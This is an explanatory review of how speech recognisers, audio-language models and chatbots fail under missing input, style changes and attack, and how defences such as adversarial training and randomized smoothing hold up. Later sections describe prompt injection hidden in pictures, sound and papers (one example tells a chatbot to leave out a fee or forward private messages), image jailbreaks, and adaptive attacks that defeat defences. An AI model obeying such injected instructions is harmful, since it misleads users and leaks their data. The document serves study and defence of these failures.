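A speech recogniser may transcribe words during a pause, when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023.

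To find invented text, the researchers ran each segment through Whisper twice and looked for transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and about an egg wash the second. The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

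The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38 per cent of those harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent of the 312; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 per cent; and false authority, such as thanking viewers or giving web addresses, in 8 per cent. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

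Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from other speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, race and education. They suspect that pauses explain it, because on average 41 per cent of the length of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent for other speakers.

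The evidence for pauses is weaker than that contrast suggests. Among speakers with aphasia, the segments with invented text were 42.4 per cent silent or wordless, and the rest were 40.6 per cent. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that took account of aphasia, the number of words and the speaker's background. In that model, going from 15 to 41 per cent without voice multiplies the odds of invented text by

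exp(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28.

A rise of 28 per cent in the odds is worth knowing about, but most segments with long pauses still produced no invented text.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains how a pause can have this effect. Whisper produces its transcript with a language model guided by the sound. When the sound carries little information, the model produces text that is likely in general, and the transcript ends only when the model outputs an end marker. Raina and colleagues' muting attack targets the same step by making the model output that marker too early.

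### Have later recognisers improved?

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12 of them. An update to Whisper probably helped, but some improvement was likely anyway, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed, and its failures vary between runs.

They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Again, these segments were chosen because *Whisper* failed on them. A rival that invented text in a random 1.4 per cent of segments would have about a 7 per cent chance (0.986¹⁸⁷) of inventing none in 187. Taken together, the five services' results suggest that they did better than Whisper in 2023, but don't rule out that they invent text at a lower rate on other recordings.

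Recognisers from other companies do invent text today. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech, tested recognisers on recordings of noise that should have produced no transcript. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25 per cent of the files, and FunASR for 29 per cent. The researchers assembled the noise files themselves, and their own system did best, producing text for 4.5 per cent.

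Newer versions of Whisper still have the problem. Zolkepli tested five versions on recordings that contained no speech. The table shows how often four of them produced words.

| Model | Room tone (42 clips) | Music (600 clips) | Other sounds (1,168 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% |
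| Malaysian fine-tune of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

These rates are far above 1.4 per cent mainly because the clips contain no speech, whereas Koenecke and colleagues had cut their recordings to fit what people said. Zolkepli found a similar contrast in real recordings, with clear failures in 54.7 per cent of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube sound but only 0.41 per cent from podcasts and videos in a collection already cut to the speech. Zolkepli also ran the models without some of the safeguards in Whisper's own software, which many companies' systems also lack. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports a lower rate for large-v3, 40.3 per cent. The rates also depend on what is counted as a failure, since every OpenAI version produced at least a full stop on every one of Zolkepli's clips.

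The Malaysian model looks by far the safest, but it also leaves out real speech. Its developers had added recordings without speech to its training, and it learned to output nothing too often. It recovered only 41.1 per cent of short phrases that people had spoken, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3, and produced nothing for 58 per cent of clips of repeated speech. A chatbot that asks for more information whatever the question has the same problem.

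Zolkepli then trained Whisper on clips with no speech and on recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model produced words on 2.4 per cent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words on 47.8 per cent of real recordings without a voice.

The evidence on later models is mixed for hesitant speakers. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified Whisper, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues identified, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) found that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4 per cent for people with aphasia and 25.0 per cent for others. The worst transcripts contained long invented passages or left out whole chunks of speech that Whisper failed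 to detect.

Whisper also tends to leave out hesitations. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), it kept only 2.5 per cent of fillers such as "um", or 40.8 per cent with a prompt meant to preserve them. Most users prefer the tidier text, but a chatbot that receives only the transcript has no sign that the user hesitated before naming a dose.

### Does the model notice that a word is missing?

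A chatbot that takes sound directly at least has a chance to notice a gap. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven audio-language models notice one. In one recording, a speaker says they like steak the most, and a typed question asks for the speaker's favourite food. The researchers replaced the word "steak" with noise or silence. For comparison, they made another copy in which they covered a minor word such as "the" or "my" instead, so the question could still be answered.

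GPT-4o scored each reply to a recording with the answer missing:

- **1** if the model asked for the missing word or said that part of the audio was missing.
- **0.5** if it declined to answer without giving that reason, for example with "I don't know".
- **0** if it gave any answer, even a lucky correct guess, or replied with something irrelevant.

The repair score *R* is the average of these, as a percentage. A response can get full marks without asking a question, so *R* is a better measure of whether a model notices the gap than of whether it asks about it. An *R* of 50 could mean either that the model explained the problem half the time or that it said "I don't know" every time. The accuracy *C* is the share of correct answers when the necessary words were audible. Huang and colleagues combine *R* and *C* with the F1 formula, so the result is low if either is low.

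They used 1,000 questions about short conversations (a set called WDYL) and 1,000 about longer recordings (SLUE-SQA-5).

| Model | Short: *C* | Short: *R* | Long: *C* | Long: *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 10.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 40.6 | 11.4 |
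| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 |

A model's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would detect the gap. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3 per cent of the short questions correctly but almost never reacted when the answer was missing. Gemini 2.5 had the highest combined score on the short conversations, 77.2, but scored only 19.1 on the long recordings, where GPT-4o led with 39.6.

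Huang and colleagues conclude that missing words are harder to notice in longer recordings. Their table doesn't support this as a general rule, since four of the seven models had a higher repair score on the long recordings. The main evidence for the conclusion is Gemini's fall from 63.0 to 11.2.

The wrong answers could sound natural. In one example, a speaker mentions liking Miami, and another replies that Boston is their favourite city. When noise covered "Boston", Audio Flamingo 3 answered Miami, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered Michigan, GPT-4o answered Paris and Gemini 2.5 answered London. Only Miami came from the recording. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the audio but no warning that anything might be missing, and a real user wouldn't give one either.

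Covering a longer stretch around the missing word improved most models' combined scores. Models also noticed obvious gaps more easily in Fan and colleagues' text problems. Telling the audio models to transcribe the recording before answering helped some slightly and others not at all.

The test resembles a dropout on a phone line, where the listener can hear that something is missing. The loss is harder to detect when an app starts recording late. If "don't cancel my order" becomes "cancel my order", no noise or silence marks the missing word, and a person hearing only the recording would also be misled. The remedy in that case is to confirm the request before acting on it.

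### Scoring 50 per cent on silence

Models can also score well above chance on audio tests when the whole recording is missing. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced every recording in three multiple-choice benchmarks with 30 seconds of silence. On a 1,000-question version of MMAU, which covers everyday sounds, music and speech, five open models averaged 49.8 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for random guessing. A model would reach 49.8 per cent if it worked out about a third of the answers without the recording and guessed the rest.

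The models did best on questions about everyday sounds (54.8 per cent), followed by music (52.0) and speech (42.7). This order makes sense if the wording helps, because people expect certain sounds in certain scenes, but it is harder to guess what a stranger said. Questions in the other benchmarks were harder to answer from the wording alone. Given silence, the models averaged 37.8 per cent on MMSU, where guessing would score 25.0, and about 36 per cent on MMAR, where it would score 29.3.

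The words of the questions and options contain most of the clues. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) gave the same MMAU questions to language models that can't process sound. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 48.3 per cent. Some clues, such as the length of an option, have nothing to do with the subject. In the team's data, the longest option was correct 45 per cent of the time, and the audio-language models chose it 43 to 52 per cent of the time.

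So getting about half the questions right on this version of MMAU is no evidence that a model can hear, and scores should be compared with those of a text-only model rather than with random guessing. But the result doesn't show that the models ignore sound when they have it. With the real recordings, López and colleagues measured 62.7 per cent for Audio Flamingo 2, 71.1 for Kimi-Audio and 68.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These scores are about 9, 13 and 20 points higher than the same models got when He and colleagues gave them silence, although the two teams may have used different prompts.

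He and colleagues say that the sound contributed nothing to an answer if the model was right both with the recording and with silence. That is too strong for any single question, because a model can use a recording and still give the answer it would have given without it. Unlike the *Mirage* experiments with pictures, these scores also don't show how readily a model makes up sounds, because a multiple-choice test gives it no way to say that the recording is silent. A tester could find out by adding that option and including some real recordings for which it would be wrong.

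## Which of these failures reach a working chatbot?

Most of the tests described so far give a model one input and check one answer. A working chatbot writes replies of any length, so nobody can list all the correct ones in advance. It also uses earlier messages, including its own, so an error caused by one message can continue into later replies. It may take text, pictures and sound together, follow rules about what to refuse, and use tools that send emails or move money. These features create new ways to fail, but in a conversation the chatbot can also check with the user before it acts.

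### One wrong word, from microphone to payment

Suppose a customer tells a bank's voice assistant, "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna", and the speech recogniser writes "fifty". Fifty pounds is an ordinary amount and the sentence is complete, so the transcript shows no sign of the error. The language model enters 50 in a payment form, and the bank's software accepts it because the account holds enough money, so the error goes through even though both the model and the software work as designed.

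Suppose the line cuts out and the recogniser writes "Transfer to Anna". This time the gap is visible, and the assistant should ask for the amount. But if the customer sent Anna £200 last week and the assistant still has that message, it may fill in 200, turning a missing amount into a wrong one. If the customer then says "the same for Ben", the assistant sends the wrong amount to Ben as well.

Let *m* be the share of requests in which the recogniser gets the amount wrong, *a* the chance that the assistant questions a wrong amount, and *u* the chance that the customer catches it when the assistant reads it back. The share of requests that end in a wrong payment is

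*m* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *u*).

If *m* is 2 per cent, *a* is zero and *u* is 90 per cent, one request in 500 goes wrong, compared with one in 50 without the read-back. The read-back only helps if it comes before the payment and states the amount, because "Shall I go ahead?" gives the customer nothing to check.

### Early tests of dialogue models

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) looked for both kinds of failure in models trained on technical-support chats about the operating system Ubuntu. Some of their edits, such as dropping common words like "the", should not have changed the reply, while others, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall", should have. They used F1 to score how well the technical verbs in each reply matched those in the reply a person had given. The table shows the results for one model before and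 after training on each kind of edit.

| Edit to the conversation | Should the reply change? | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Common words dropped | No | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Machine-written paraphrase | No | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Verb negated | Yes | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 5.43 |

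The paraphrases did the most harm, although some lost part of the meaning. Negating a verb made no significant difference to the score, and Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored the change. But the score was only about 6 out of 100, so low that a model could change its reply completely and still score the same. A second measure compares the replies before and after a change, and a value of 1 means that they have the same meaning. It gave 0.69 for negation and 0.71 for a word swap. So the model did change its replies after a negation, but hardly more than after a harmless word swap.

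For the harmless edits, the remedy was to train the model to give its usual reply to the altered text. For the edits that reversed the meaning, that would have taught the wrong lesson, so Niu and Bansal added a penalty:

max(0, *M* + log *P*(original reply | altered text) − log *P*(original reply | original text)).

The penalty disappears once the original reply is less likely after the altered text than after the original text by a margin *M*. This teaches the model to drop its old reply but doesn't teach it a better one. Training on all the harmless edits together also improved replies to unaltered conversations. People preferred the trained model's replies in 49 per cent of comparisons and the original model's in 28 per cent. After training on negation, people preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's, by 41 to 34 per cent.

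Niu and Bansal also tested two programs that each had a private list and had to chat and make guesses to find the one entry on both lists. The programs succeeded 94 per cent of the time with normal messages, 82 per cent when every word was random, and 95 per cent when the names were kept and all other words were random. A dialogue system can therefore complete its task almost every time while ignoring most of the words it receives.

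Another early study, *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018), looked for inputs that would trigger insulting or malicious replies. Using the models' weights, He and Glass found inputs that made many such sentences about as likely as ordinary replies, even in models trained on polite conversations. Very few of those sentences appeared when the model always chose its most likely next word, so the risk came mainly from random sampling.

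### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages, so each message leaves something out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic, and split each into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

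In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. He needs five hours because he gains only 12 an hour. A model given the problem without the melting might answer three hours, and would then have to abandon that answer once the melting was added.

On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46 per cent. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the cause. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

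Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times and separated two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, so they conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able. The measures exaggerate this contrast on tasks where answers are marked only right or wrong. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two conversations out of ten still has an aptitude of 100, so a fall from ten successes to two would count entirely as lost reliability. A user who has only one conversation can't tell lost reliability from lost ability.

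The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then kept relying on those guesses. Repeating every piece in a last message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 per cent, but it scored 91 per cent when it received the same pieces with no earlier conversation, so the earlier exchange still lowered its score. Someone whose chatbot has gone wrong may do better to start a new conversation with all the facts in one message.

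Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of the harm comes from the model's own replies. They repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and the losses varied widely between tasks and models. A model that did well on complete instructions didn't necessarily cope better when they came in pieces. They then replayed nearly 3,000 of the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, perhaps partly because the replacement also removed useful replies.

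Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 48 per cent of the conversations with a right-or-wrong task, at least one replacement turned failure into success. That figure probably overstates the harm done by single replies, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed by luck. The models ran at the setting that minimises randomness, which should make such luck rarer, but Laban and colleagues found that results still varied a good deal even then.

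Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. A training result in *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports the view that the models have the ability. The small model Llama-3.1-8B learned to hold back its answer until it had the whole request, and its score on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. The simulated users always supplied every fact eventually, but real users may not, so a chatbot also has to recognise when to stop waiting and ask.

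### How a patient writes

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects medical advice. They altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some edits added typing errors or extra spaces, some made the patient sound anxious or dramatic, and some changed or removed references to gender. The only details removed were gender markers, in cases where gender didn't matter medically, so the study doesn't show what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom.

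Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, answered the messages. A smaller model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Because a model can give different advice in response to the same message, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. They also edited 1,333 case descriptions and measured how often the models reached the right diagnosis from the written case and in a simulated conversation.

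| Edit | Extra changes in advice on self-care | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home | Diagnostic accuracy: written case | Diagnostic accuracy: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.8% | −7.0% | −6.5% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.1% | −8.7% | −9.1% |
| Gender removed | 7.4% | 3.3% | −8.5% | −7.3% |
| Anxious, uncertain tone | 9.8% | 2.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9% | 5.9% | not tested | not tested |

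Extra spaces change nothing a clinician would consider, so a model that responds to them is clearly over-sensitive. The effect of tone is less clear, because a language model rewrote those messages and a more dramatic account of a symptom may reasonably suggest a different urgency. The paper also says that conversation amplifies the problem, but its figures show almost the same loss of accuracy in conversation as with the written case.

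The follow-up study *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edited only gender and tone, and had physicians judge the edited cases too. It compared more than 7,000 judgements from ten physicians with those of five models. On unedited cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5 per cent). A dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10 points and that of the open model Qwen2.5-32B by 16.

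The researchers then kept only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same, to exclude edits that had medically changed the case. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four edits, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' scores hardly changed, but selecting cases by their majority view made that likely, so the comparison favors the physicians. The models' losses are still hard to explain by a change in the patient's condition.

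The first study stresses that edits led models to recommend too little care, while the second found that models recommended too much even before the edits, and more so after them. The first counted changes towards less care separately, and an unstable model can shift towards less care in some cases and more in others. The two studies also used different models and cases. Together they are good evidence that style affects the advice, but not that it pushes every model the same way. Both mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier.

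### False cues in speech and on screen

An attacker who controls a video can put the same false information into both the sound and the picture. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice that named a wrong answer, put the wrong answer on screen as text, or did both. These attacks required no access to the models' weights. They also tested misleading typed text, but only by itself.

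The table shows how often four models gave the attacker's answer to questions about which object was visible or audible. Without an attack, the rates were close to zero.

| Model | Visible object: speech | Visible object: screen text | Visible object: both | Audible object: speech | Audible object: screen text | Audible object: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% |
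| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

Combining speech and screen text greatly strengthened the attack on the small open model. Against the two strongest Gemini models, it helped only on questions about sound. When the voice and the text named different wrong answers, they mostly weakened each other.

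Gemini 3.7 Flash looks almost immune in the first columns, but it did much worse on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. When the voice stated one of the answer options, the model chose that option 43 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the voice. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 10 to 32 per cent. Random speech had almost no effect on the two models tested with it, so the content of the speech made the difference. People might also give some weight to a voice that announces the answer, but the study did not test this.

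Most of these attacks were obvious to listeners, who noticed the added voice every time at the standard volume. When the voice was quiet enough that they missed it in 77 per cent of ratings, Qwen gave the attacker's answer 21.9 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 18.3 per cent with the voice muted. But when a system processes videos automatically, there may be nobody listening who could notice the voice.

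A robot task shows how a false cue could lead to an action. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received two camera images and a spoken instruction, and had to choose one of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice named a different task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. When matching text also appeared in the camera image, it chose that task in 140. No robot carried out the choices, and the model could not ask which instruction to follow, as a person who heard conflicting orders probably would.

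### Instructions hidden in pictures and sound

Unlike a false cue, which misinforms the model, prompt injection gives it instructions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a scanned letter, and small print in the letter tells AI systems to leave out the cancellation fee. If the chatbot follows that instruction, the added text has made it omit the fee, and the user has no reason to suspect the omission. If the chatbot can send emails, a similar instruction could make it forward private messages.

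The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to follow instructions, but nothing in the tokens reliably shows who has the authority to give them. In a picture or recording, as Jain and colleagues describe, the instruction may be readable text or speech, or it may be a computed disturbance that people would not recognise as an instruction. The injected material can come from someone other than the chatbot's user, in a web page, attachment or video that the user opened in good faith.

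Pictures and sound also make filtering harder. A developer can search a document for suspicious sentences before the model processes it, but a text filter can't examine an instruction that exists only as pixels or sound. The filter can check a transcript of a recording, but this works only if the speech recogniser detects the same words as the model.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the chatbot is allowed to do. A chatbot that can only write a summary can mislead its user, while one with access to a bank account can also spend money. A test that records only whether the model repeated the injected words does not measure this difference.

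### Attacks on refusals

Some attackers want the chatbot to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. Of the 65 works tabulated in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 21 attack safety rules in this way, and 20 aim to make a model's answers wrong. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that attackers can also spread a harmful purpose over several messages in a conversation.

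The earlier attacks that make a model misdescribe an image transfer well from public image encoders to commercial chatbots, but attacks on refusals have been much harder to transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would make models comply with harmful requests. They had full access to the models they attacked, and tested more than 40 open models. The images worked on the models they were built for, but had little or no effect on others. They transferred partially only between near copies, such as two versions of a model from different stages of the same training run.

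Sharing an image encoder with the attacked model did not make a model more vulnerable. The encoder's role may explain why images that cause false descriptions transfer between models and these images did not. An image can cause a false description just by misleading the encoder, but to defeat a refusal it also has to change how the language model responds to a request it has interpreted correctly. That response depends on training that differs between models.

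The later successes against GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 result, because those attacks changed how the models described images, not whether they refused requests. The 2024 result concerns images computed from gradients, so it doesn't show that commercial chatbots are safe from all image attacks. An attacker can also put readable words in a picture, which doesn't require transferring anything from another model.

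Content moderation is a related safeguard, in which a model judges material instead of answering a request. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested whether added speech could make Qwen2.5-Omni-7B label harmful videos as harmless, again without access to its weights. The share of harmful videos it labelled correctly fell from an already low 26 per cent to 8 per cent. The speech also made it less likely to label harmless videos as harmful, so the attack shifted its answers towards "harmless" in general.

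Whether pictures and voice are weaker points than text seems to depend on the model. In the WorldSense test of misleading cues, typed text was the most effective against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while on-screen text was the most effective against the other two Gemini models. Speech was the least effective against three of the four. The order could be different for requests a chatbot should refuse, because developers train refusals separately and may have used mostly typed requests. A fair comparison would require giving the same model the same requests as text, pictures and speech.

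### From the laboratory to real incidents

The multi-turn study used simulated users, the patient studies used rewritten messages, and the robot never moved. These experiments show that a failure is possible and roughly how often it occurs under set conditions. A failure counts as an incident only if it happens in a system that people are using, and there is less evidence of such failures.

Some attacks have been used outside the laboratory. Criminals made the phishing pages that NIST describes, although their target was a detector and not a chatbot. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 draft research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to give only positive reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny letters so that people would not see them. Nikkei's report documents real attempts at prompt injection, but not whether any reviewer's chatbot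 followed the instructions.

Failures that involve no attacker also reach products. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a medical transcription tool based on Whisper, the speech recogniser in which Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text. The tool, made by Nabla, deleted the original recordings, so nobody could check a doubtful transcript against what the patient had said. We can tell from the report that many patients were exposed to the risk, but not how many transcripts contained invented text.

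Incident records probably miss errors of omission more often than errors of commission. A journalist can find a hidden instruction because it stays in the document, and a customer will notice a payment of the wrong amount. But people may never learn that a summary left out the cancellation fee, or that the advice they received ignored a word the speech recogniser dropped.

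## Do defences hold, and when can a robustness score be trusted?

Users may never notice many of these failures, so developers try to prevent them in advance and use test scores to judge whether they have succeeded. The four main defences are training the model on attacked inputs, adding random noise to guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer, cleaning the input, and detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs. Researchers designed all four mainly to counter material that an attacker adds or alters, and these defences do much less about missing material.

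### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues studied, looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging permitted change to each example:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over size(*d*) ≤ *e* of *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*; *θ*)].

The inner maximization represents the attack, and projected gradient descent approximates it. Each training step uses the current weights to generate an attacked example, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that example.

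The method assumes that attackers will keep to the kind and size of change used in training. It also assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label *y*. If one does, the method teaches the model over-stability. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked a network trained this way by changing each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network still classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, whereas a standard network got almost none right under such an attack.

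Adversarial training can cover deletions from the input as well as additions and changes, but only if the trainer sets the right target response. If a deletion removes a fact needed for the answer, the target must change from answering to abstaining, as it did when Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on incomplete problems.

It is hard to know which attacks to train text models on, because people rewrite sentences far more freely than a program that swaps words. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, found that training on small automatic edits did not make classifiers more robust to human attackers. They got better results by training a language model to imitate earlier human attacks and adding its output to the classifiers' training data.

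In one of their tests, a classifier decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. When trained on the human attacks alone, it scored 32.5 and 29.4 per cent on two later rounds of human attacks. The improved classifier scored 43.4 and 40.2 per cent, which is still weak, since guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent. People had written the later attacks against other models, and nobody tried to break the improved classifier.

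### A guarantee from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build such a defence from any image classifier. The system adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each of many copies of a picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

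Suppose the most common label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂. The result of the vote can't change if the L2 size of the attacker's change is less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If *σ* is 0.5 and the classifier gives one label to 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies and another to the remaining 2.3 per cent, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2 and −2. The guaranteed radius is then 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

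The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. With two labels, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. Even then, the original label keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − size(*d*)/*σ*)

of the copies, which stays above one half until the change reaches *R*. The argument makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the change, so a cleverer search can't defeat it.

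The table gives results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the picture within the given radius will alter the label.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a change of 1/255 to every value has an L2 size of 1.5. A change of 16/255, the largest limit in Li and colleagues' attacks on commercial chatbots, has a size of about 24.

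The guarantee covers both adding and removing content within the radius, but removing anything visible usually exceeds it. Blacking out a mid-grey square of 10 by 10 pixels changes 300 colour values by 0.5 each, a change of √(300 × 0.5²) ≈ 8.7. If a removal is small enough to stay within the radius, the model's answer is guaranteed not to change, which is useful only if the answer should stay the same.

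Certifying one ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the guarantee was wrong. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained 12 per cent of the time because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause needless abstentions by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied.

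*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that randomized smoothing requires neither Gaussian noise nor continuous data, so it could in principle apply to text. But counting votes is harder for a chatbot, because two replies can differ in wording and mean the same thing.

### Cleaning the input or rejecting it

Cleaning an input before it reaches the model assumes that an attacker's changes are easier to destroy than the original content. A system might compress or crop a picture, or rebuild it from patches of clean photographs. Compression also stopped Carlini and Wagner's altered speech recordings from fooling the model, until the pair made the added sound louder.

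This defence cleans what the user sent, so it can't restore a fact the user left out. Software that fills such a gap with plausible material makes the omission harder to notice.

A detector tries to recognise and block attacks, assuming that they look different from ordinary inputs. Most detectors look for material an attacker has added, such as instructions injected into a document. They could also catch some omissions, since a simple program can check whether a picture is attached or whether a recording contains a long gap. It is much harder to notice that a question about a dose leaves out the patient's weight, because the detector has to work out what the answer depends on.

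### Why defences pass a test and then fail

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had reported robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that cause errors.

A defence can, for example, round pixel values. A slight change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and still apply it when checking whether the attack works. If a defence transforms the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random transformations.

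With attacks adapted in this way, the team defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of them.

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
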